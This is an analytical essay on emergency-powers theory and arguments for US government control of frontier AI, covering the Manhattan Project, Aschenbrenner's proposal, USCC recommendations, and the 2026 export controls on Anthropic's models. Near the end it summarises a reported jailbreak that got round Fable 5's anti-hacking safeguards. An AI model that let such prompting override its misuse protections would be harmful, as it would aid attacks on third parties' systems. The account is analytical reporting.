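# National-security arguments for government takeover of frontier AI, and the emergency logic behind them

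## Emergency rule and the Manhattan Project precedent

Several proposals call for a government-led AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The best known come from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner and from a US congressional commission in 2024. They raise the question of who may decide that the normal rules no longer apply if artificial intelligence becomes a matter of national survival. A state can fund AI companies, direct their work, license what they release or own them outright. Takeover here means state control over what the companies build and release, with or without ownership. Nationalisation is the narrower case in which the state owns the companies or their assets.

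The emergency argument relies on several technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build a better one sooner. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. The argument is that if AGI could set off an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and a rival could gain that lead by stealing one file.

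The idea that such a danger frees a government from ordinary procedure is much older than computers.

### Three accounts of emergency rule

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the executive may act for the public good without the law's direction, "and sometimes even against it", a power he called prerogative. He reasoned that legislators cannot foresee every accident, are not always in session, and move too slowly in a crisis when the assembly is large. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. That person breaks the law but may still deserve a pardon, even a reward. Where the law is silent, Locke held, the executive's discretion lasts only until the legislature can conveniently meet and provide for the case.

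Locke sees a danger even in rulers who use this power well. People who trust a good prince do not object when he exceeds the law, and worse successors then cite his acts as precedent. Locke therefore repeats the saying that the reigns of good princes have been "most dangerous to the liberties of their people". He argues that the people may limit prerogative by statute, since this takes nothing from the prince that ever belonged to him. But he offers no institutional remedy when the executive abuses the power and also controls when the legislature meets. There is then no judge on earth, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", meaning resistance.

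The burning-house analogy also makes emergencies seem easier to recognize than they are, because everyone in the street can see a fire. When the evidence of danger is secret, the public has to trust officials that emergency measures are necessary.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later served the Nazi regime, built a theory on the question that Locke left to heaven. *Political Theology* (Schmitt, 1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." In a state of exception, the state suspends ordinary law in the name of saving the political order. Schmitt argues that every legal rule presupposes a normal situation. No rule can describe in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end one, so somebody has to decide both, and a constitution can at most specify who. If nobody can check that person, that person is the sovereign, regardless of what the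 constitution provides for normal times.

The premise is plausible, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Even if a law cannot list the right measures, it can specify who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and who may cancel it. Schmitt partly concedes this when he accepts that time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant, though they would not remove it.

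Those limits separate emergency powers from a state of exception. Emergency powers are those a legal system gives the executive for use in a crisis. Schmitt did not count every emergency decree as an exception, because he reserved that term for "principally unlimited authority". Giorgio Agamben's *State of Exception* (2005) describes a French law of 1878 that set clear limits. Only a statute could declare a state of siege, and only for foreign war or armed insurrection. If the Chamber of Deputies was not sitting, the head of state could act alone but had to convene parliament within two days. As written, American statutes such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 also grant emergency powers rather than create a state of exception.

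Weimar Germany is a less clear case, because Article 48 of its constitution was formally an emergency power but in practice moved a long way towards the exception. The article let the president take the measures necessary to restore order and suspend seven named articles on basic rights. It promised a further law to set the limits, but parliament never passed one. By Agamben's count, governments used the article on more than 250 occasions, and from 1930 they ruled through it while parliament hardly met.

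The Italian philosopher Agamben thinks that such drift is the general pattern and that the exception has become a normal way to govern. His strongest evidence comes from France, where the habit spread from war to economics and from one party to the next. In 1924 the Poincaré government obtained special powers over finance for four months to defend the franc. In 1935 the Laval government issued more than 500 decrees with the force of law for a similar purpose. The left, under Léon Blum, attacked the practice as fascist, then took office and in 1937 asked parliament for full powers of its own. Agamben also cites President George W. Bush's order of November 2001, which allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism, and argues that governments no longer even need to declare an exception formally.

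He overstates his case when he writes that constitutional dictatorship leads "inevitably" to a totalitarian regime. By his own account France lifted its wartime state of siege in October 1919, and the republic survived for another two decades. His history supports the narrower claim that once a government has used an exceptional power against one danger, its successors find it easier to use against the next.

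### How an issue becomes an emergency

Schmitt asks who decides in an emergency, but the decision also needs other people to accept it. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the process of gaining that acceptance securitisation. Someone first presents an issue as a threat to survival, which then leads an audience to accept measures outside normal politics.

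1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister, an agency or a prominent expert, takes up an issue.
2. The speaker names something valuable that is in danger. This threatened object is usually the nation, though it can be a way of life or all of humanity.
3. The speaker claims that the danger is existential and that delay could be fatal.
4. An audience accepts or rejects the claim.
5. If the audience accepts it, the government can take an extraordinary measure that would have failed in ordinary politics.

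An attempt at securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees, yet the theory's own adherents are least satisfied with its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, points out that the founders never explained how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim, and that there is often more than one audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but won the formal consent of Parliament, which was enough. Stritzel (2007) found deeper tensions in the theory, which treats the word "security" both as having power of its own and as a bid that other people must accept.

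The theory also does not establish whether a threat is real. A danger is securitised when somebody successfully portrays it as existential, and it may in fact be existential. Showing that an argument about AI follows these five steps therefore does not refute it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, including Aschenbrenner's essay. They distinguish two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat language names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes diffuse future harms and leads to precautions, safety margins and regulation. In their coding, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. The coders marked "risk" only about three times as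 often as "threat" overall, so frequency alone does not explain the gap. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The sample is small and the coding involved judgement, but these texts clearly tended to link adversaries with militarization and risk with regulation.

Who is said to be threatened matters as much. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the technical organisations tended to speak of a danger to humanity, which calls for coordination between states. A danger to the nation points towards rivalry with other states, which hinders that coordination. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast about superintelligence and still disagree about whether the response should be a treaty or a national crash programme.

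### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had its origins in a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter, largely the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The warning met nearly all the conditions described in securitisation theory, including an eminent speaker and a hostile power, but it led to very little at first. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, whose first grant for experiments was $6,000, and the work stayed small for two years.

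Better evidence changed officials' minds. In 1941 a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt backed a larger programme that October, and on 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, his science administrators launched the full effort. The Army took over construction in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

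*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* says the programme directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, and that the B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion. Beyond its size, the project was unusual because Groves and his staff secretly put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes.

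Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number who knew at seven or eight. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders hid the money in appropriations bills and told other members that the items were part of the war effort and could not be questioned. When Senator Harry Truman began asking about the unexplained expenses, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he had become president.

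Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote that he and General George Marshall had testified off the record in closed sessions, and that a House subcommittee had heard about the project "in a general way". Members had also learned a good deal from their own constituents. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. So quite a few members knew that something large was under way, but very few knew what it was, and a legislature in that position can approve funding without being able to judge its purpose.

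The Manhattan Project fits securitisation theory awkwardly, because the theory involves an audience accepting that there is an emergency, and almost nobody knew about the project. Congress had declared war in December 1941, and officials relied on that consent to build a weapon that neither Congress nor the public had discussed. The original reason for the project was fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work continued, and the United States used the weapon against Japan in August 1945.

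Open debate came afterwards and led to the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It set up a joint committee of Congress with a right to be kept informed. It also turned wartime state control and secrecy into lasting law. The government kept a monopoly on fissile material and, with minor exceptions, on the plants that produced it. The act banned private patents on nuclear weapons. It also created a legal category, "restricted data", which made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it, whether or not that person worked for the state. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but restricted data remains part of American law.

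In 1946 Congress reviewed the emergency arrangement and put civilians in charge of it, as admirers of the project can fairly point out. But Congress never had the chance to decide whether to create the bomb, the factories and the secrecy, because they already existed by then.

### Five questions for an emergency claim

The theory and the atomic history together suggest the following questions, though no single author poses them as a set. They apply to any claim that a danger frees a government from its normal rules.

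1. *What is the threat?* Investigators could go and look for a German bomb. "The danger of AI" may mean a stolen model, a rival's lead or a system that nobody can control, and these do not share a remedy.
2. *Why is there no time?* Locke's argument needs a danger that will not wait for the legislature. Anyone who borrows it owes an estimate of how long the danger will in fact wait.
3. *Why will ordinary law not do?* A new statute, or an emergency power with limits already attached, may be enough.
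4. *Who decides?* Someone declares the emergency, and someone else may or may not be able to overrule the declaration. Overruling it is hard when the person who declares it also controls the evidence.
5. *What ends the emergency?* It could be a date, a vote or the disappearance of the threat. The Manhattan Project had no such stopping point, and when the German threat disappeared the work went on.

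## The case for a government AGI project

The best-known argument that the US government should take charge of AGI is *The Project*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 as part of a series. "The Project" is also his name for the government effort. He is specific about the threat and why he thinks there is no time and ordinary law is inadequate, but much vaguer about who decides and what would end the emergency.

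### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the argument runs like this:

1. *Superintelligence will be decisive in war.* A lead of a few months could settle a conflict, and by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. *Private labs cannot keep it from China.* By itself, no startup can stop a major state's spies from copying the model weights.
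3. *No chief executive should command such a weapon.* Nobody would let a businessman control the nuclear arsenal.
4. *Commercial rivalry prevents caution.* Competing labs have a reason to race through the intelligence explosion, and some will neglect safety to win.
5. *Regulation is too slow.* Writing safety standards takes years, while the crisis will be "more like fighting a war".
6. *So the state must lead.*

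The military premise comes first because it makes the others urgent. Aschenbrenner puts AGI in the same class as nuclear weapons. He expects superhuman hacking, drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy a nuclear deterrent in a first strike, and new biological weapons. He wants superintelligence used first to build defences against these threats. Nobody can test this forecast in advance, and it depends on the intelligence explosion. If AI improved at a steady pace instead, a lead of a few months would matter far less.

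Theft is the most concrete of the dangers. *The Project* lists the protections Aschenbrenner thinks will be needed once stealing the model weights becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence: extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside a sealed government facility, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical security for the data centres. Only a government can supply some of these. He writes that security alone is in some sense enough to make the government project necessary. The need for security certainly shows that the state has to help guard the labs, but not necessarily that it has to run them. Private contractors already build secret aircraft under government security rules while still running their own factories.

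He argues against private command because automation could let a lab's chief executive overthrow the government. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. By the time a lab has superintelligence, he reasons, AI will do most of its employees' work, so the chief executive wouldn't need their cooperation. The labs' weak internal controls are another danger, because an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

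Aschenbrenner answers the frequent objection that a government project is drastic by arguing that "the radical proposal is taking a bet on private AI CEOs" who would hold military power and might or might not use it kindly. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained that power for hundreds of years, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably thinking of OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. This is a strong reply to defenders of the status quo, but a weaker one to people who want neither a chief executive nor a general to hold such power.

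Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but argues that it would fail in a fast crisis. He imagines that tests of whether the AI is under control give ambiguous results, and that delaying the next training run by three months would provide more certainty. Then intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. No safety standard written years earlier could determine whether to delay, and rival labs could not easily agree to wait. A merged project could at least decide to use part of its lead for safety.

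This is Locke's case for prerogative, applied to a crisis that changes every week. The answer to Schmitt, that a law can still limit who decides and for how long, applies here too. Aschenbrenner thinks startups would handle such a crisis worse than a government would, but he is not confident that a government would handle it competently.

### From alarm to a merged lab

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and then suddenly, as it did with Covid in the spring of 2020. He recalls that in February and early March, cases were growing exponentially and hardly anyone took them seriously. Within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. For AI, he thought the trigger might be a system that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical infrastructure on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

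The dates in *The Project* are approximate and overlap:

| When | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving |
| 2026–27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026–28 | The government project is under way |
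| 2027–28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| 2028–29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

A frightened Congress spent very fast during the pandemic, but that is poor evidence that fear leads to state control of an industry. The federal government paid for vaccines and promised to buy them, but the companies that made them stayed private and kept their own managers.

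Aschenbrenner does not expect literal nationalisation, though he thinks it possible. He predicts "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The government, the labs and the big cloud companies might form a joint venture through defence contracts, and the labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time. This would be a takeover without nationalisation, since the companies might keep their shareholders but would no longer decide what to build. As he points out, private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his plan would leave more in private hands than is allowed for those weapons.

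He also proposes some safeguards. Congress would have to approve the trillions involved, and he wants it to act as a check on the Project too. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he advises against repeating that secrecy. He suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials. Allies would provide another check, through a pact modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on nuclear weapons and agreed not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries might join the pact for superintelligence. Other states would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

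These safeguards are thin. The Quebec Agreement was secret, which makes it an odd model for an effort that should keep Congress informed. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to take up civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", but he does not say who would declare that it had. He does describe designing checks and balances as an urgent problem that hardly anyone has worked on.

### A forecast and a recommendation

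Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks a government project will come whether anyone likes it or not. Yet he spends much of *The Project* arguing that the country needs one, and he calls it the only sane option.

Forecasting a government AGI project requires different evidence from recommending one. The forecast concerns how officials behave when frightened, so Covid and the atomic bomb are relevant precedents, and events can prove it wrong. The recommendation depends on whether the state would handle superintelligence better than the labs would. A government project could therefore happen on schedule and be a disaster, or never happen even though the country needed one.

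Aschenbrenner argues that if a government takeover is coming anyway, an early one is better because it leaves a couple of years to improve security, brief officials and build a working merged lab. If the government waits until the last moment, he warns, thieves will already have the weights. This is sensible advice for anyone who is sure that a takeover is coming. But officials who believe the forecast may make it come true, and that would not show that the project was wise.

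### What the Commission asked for

Five months after the essay, the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI gained official support. In November 2024, all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The USCC, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, can only make recommendations. The report contains 32, including ten that the members considered most important. The first of those ten was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire an AGI capability.

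The Commission named two specific actions under this heading:

- Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others.
- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that ranks defence orders.

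The Commission proposed money and priority, but it did not propose to seize the companies, license their models or decide what they may release. These measures resemble ordinary defence procurement on a very large scale more than the Manhattan Project, which worked under Army command and in government-owned plants. They would still involve some compulsion, because a company must generally accept rated orders for things it already supplies, but its owners and managers would stay in place.

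The stated goal is also unclear. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part of that definition but not the second. The difference matters to Congress because a programme to match human workers would be a much smaller undertaking than one to build superintelligence.

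The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, found that China was making rapid advances and large investments in AI, including for autonomous weapons and military decision-making. The Commission also warned that Chinese users could use cloud services to access advanced computing power outside China. But it judged that China was having "mixed success" overall. The United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and the United States led in total computing power and AI models. Each country had some strengths in data.

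These findings support concern about a capable rival, but they do not show a race to AGI. None of the chapter's key findings describes a Chinese AGI programme. The closest thing to an argument for haste is a general claim that the country that leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. The Commission does describe earlier Chinese state drives, including the one that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, so it had reason to think Beijing could mount another. Yet the same report lists the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's weaknesses and does not explain why an American crash programme would avoid them.

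Later testimony makes the race look even less certain. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper by the Commission's own staff, argues that even if American controls on training hardware succeed, China could build an advantage from the data its factories produce, using open models that need less computing power. In that case a country could reach AGI first and still fall behind in industry.

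In its next two annual reports the Commission put its emphasis elsewhere. The USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) includes a single new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The large technology initiative that made the headline in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) was for quantum technology. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's effort to control AI at every level, from chips to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission responded with proposals for restrictions:

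- Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would need independent safety assessments and time-limited authorisation for designated sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure.
- Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

Radio Free Asia does not mention an AGI programme, but it describes only some of the 30 recommendations, so the omission is weak evidence that the Commission has dropped the idea.

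### Securing a project

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission worked out how to protect a national project from spies, although the threat of espionage is part of the argument for one. Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, took up that problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Its researchers refer to both earlier proposals and say they spent 12 months working on how to set up and secure such a project, which they warn would not be easy. They judge that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access of some kind.

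Proponents of a government project worry about sabotage as well as espionage. Preventing theft means controlling who can copy a file, but a saboteur may not need the file if he can damage the power supply or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. A secure project would therefore have to vet its researchers, check its suppliers and protect its sites.

If Gladstone's judgement is right, merging the labs would carry its own risk. A government that gathered researchers from every company at one site might bring the spies along with them, and the site would hold every company's secrets. The government would have to vet researchers before the merger. That takes time, which is a good argument for Aschenbrenner's early start and an equally good one for tightening security at the existing labs now, whether or not a national project follows.

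### Other remedies for the same danger

Not everyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to its current owners wants a government project. In October and November 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman, known for critical reporting on the American war on terror, called for taking the AI companies from their owners. That goes further than Aschenbrenner, who would let the companies continue as contractors, and much further than the Commission, which would pay them.

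In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked for a pause and a ban. A ban would restrict what AI companies may build without putting the state in charge of building it. Sanders and Aschenbrenner both think that ordinary politics is responding too slowly, but Aschenbrenner wants the government to get to superintelligence first, while Sanders wants development to stop.

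The state could also own part of the industry for reasons unrelated to an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats public shareholdings mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth AI creates. A government could collect dividends from such shares without directing a lab's research.

### Which premises call for a takeover

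Most of Aschenbrenner's premises support some kind of public control but don't require a takeover. If superintelligence will be decisive in war, the government has good reason to fund it, buy it and keep it from enemies, as it does with weapons that private companies make. If spies are likely to steal the weights, the government can require strict security for a licence to train large models. If competition makes labs reckless, an enforced limit on how fast any of them can develop AI would remove the advantage of cutting corners.

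The case for takeover in particular combines the claim that no private person should command superintelligence with the claim that regulation cannot keep up with the crisis. If one lab's system could overpower the government, fines and inspections after the event are useless, and somebody accountable has to control the system before anyone uses it. If the situation also changes every week, that person cannot wait for an agency to write rules. A licensing law might be enough if events moved more slowly. And if private command were acceptable, the state could leave fast decisions to the labs, as it leaves many urgent decisions to private hospitals and airlines.

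Even together, these claims do not rule out a ban. Aschenbrenner's argument against one also requires that a rival will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and that no agreement could prevent it. He thought China would probably launch a formidable AGI effort by the time the US government took AGI seriously. The Commission's findings do not establish that China had done so by 2024, and Chan's testimony suggests it had not. There is still some danger, because Beijing could change its mind quickly and a Chinese lab might build superintelligence without instructions from the state. But the choice between a crash programme and a treaty depends on whether a rival would build it and whether an agreement could prevent that, and advocates of a crash programme have supported this part of their case least.

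None of the premises requires nationalisation, because once a government can decide what a lab builds, who works there and what it releases, owning the shares would add little to national security. Those who want public ownership need a further argument about who should profit from AI, or about how far the state can control a company it does not own.

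## How the US government could take control, and what it did in 2026

Congress has never passed a law for taking charge of an AI company. A president who wanted to do so would have to rely on older statutes that Congress wrote with steel, oil and arms sales in mind. The main ones differ in who can start them and who can stop them:

| Power | Who triggers it | Who can review it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
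| Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act (DPA) | The president, usually through an agency | Courts, and Congress whenever the act comes up for renewal | When the company has filled the order; the power to issue new ones runs out on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president, by declaring a national emergency | Courts, and Congress by a joint resolution that the president can veto | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
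| An export-control letter to one company | The Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds | When the department withdraws it |

### Priority orders

Title I of the DPA lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A DO rating ranks below the DX rating that the Commission asked for, but it still puts an order ahead of those from a company's ordinary customers. Suppliers must give the work the same priority. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for computing time, a cloud company would have to serve it before its commercial customers, and the maker of any chips needed for the job would have to fill the chip order first too. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by sending scarce chips to one buyer. To control a civilian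 market this way, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence.

A power over things a company already sells might not let the government make a lab train a new kind of model, drop its safety limits or hold back a release. Allocation might come closer to that kind of control, since a president who controlled the supply of chips could deny a lab computing power without telling it what to build. No administration has tried that. The nearest precedent is a milder order from October 2023, in which President Biden used the act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

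Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act for Covid supplies, clean energy and minerals. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, and for petrol and diesel in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties. His main complaint is about subsidies to favoured industries, and courts may interpret "national defence" more strictly when the government gives orders than when it gives out money.

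In September 2026 Trump said that the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national-security laws already gave the government enough power to deal with threats from AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported the remark and experts' warning that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models.

The act is still in force as of 5 December 2026. Most of it was due to lapse on 30 September, but a stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A bill to renew it for five years was pending in August, but Congress does not appear to have passed that bill or any other renewal beyond 11 December. A lapse would have only a partial effect. After the act lapsed in autumn 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could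 not issue new rated contracts but that existing ones continued. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### Declared emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out a procedure for using emergency powers, but the powers themselves come from other laws. The president proclaims an emergency, names the statutes to be used and informs Congress. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but because the president can veto that, opponents in practice need two thirds of both houses. Emergencies expire after a year, but presidents can renew them indefinitely. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

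For AI, the most relevant power that such a declaration unlocks is IEEPA, which covers an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. That could cut a lab off from foreign customers and investors, but it would not put the government in charge of the lab's research. IEEPA also forbids controls on "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a model's answers arguably count as such. The same essay mentions an emergency already in force, which Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American information technology. That emergency was designed to deal with imports, so it is poorly suited to exports of American models.

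### A letter to one company

The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian technologies need an export licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

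BIS can make new rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The 2018 act also exempts export controls from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's decision in court, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

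### Seizure and its price

None of these laws lets the president simply take a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman tried to do so without a law, ordering his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

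Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized a frontier lab today would probably be near the weak end of this scale. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. A narrower power survives in the law on military conscription, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but no president has tried to use it on a company whose main asset is a computer file.

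Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. Anthropic's latest valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's reporting in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Only Congress could appropriate that much money. Restricting what a company may sell costs the Treasury almost nothing, because courts rarely treat it as a taking. A government that wants control therefore has a strong reason to avoid nationalisation.

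### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

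The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this does not forbid licensing under other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their own systems.

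At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but, according to News Times, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody that night, including Americans.

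#### The government's account

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the export controls. In Rozenshtein's summary of it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

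*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar account from an unnamed official, who said that the jailbroken model was Mythos and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. This is a different reason from a fault in Fable 5, and it implies that the restriction would end when the government had secured its own computers, which Anthropic could not do for it, rather than when Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak.

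Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing frontier models.

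The government had reason to hurry. Earlier that year, Anthropic itself had considered a model of this class too disruptive for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If a jailbreak had exposed such a model's full hacking ability to hundreds of millions of people, ordinary rule-making would have been far too slow.

#### The company's account

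In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. By the company's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic argued that no frontier lab could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute.

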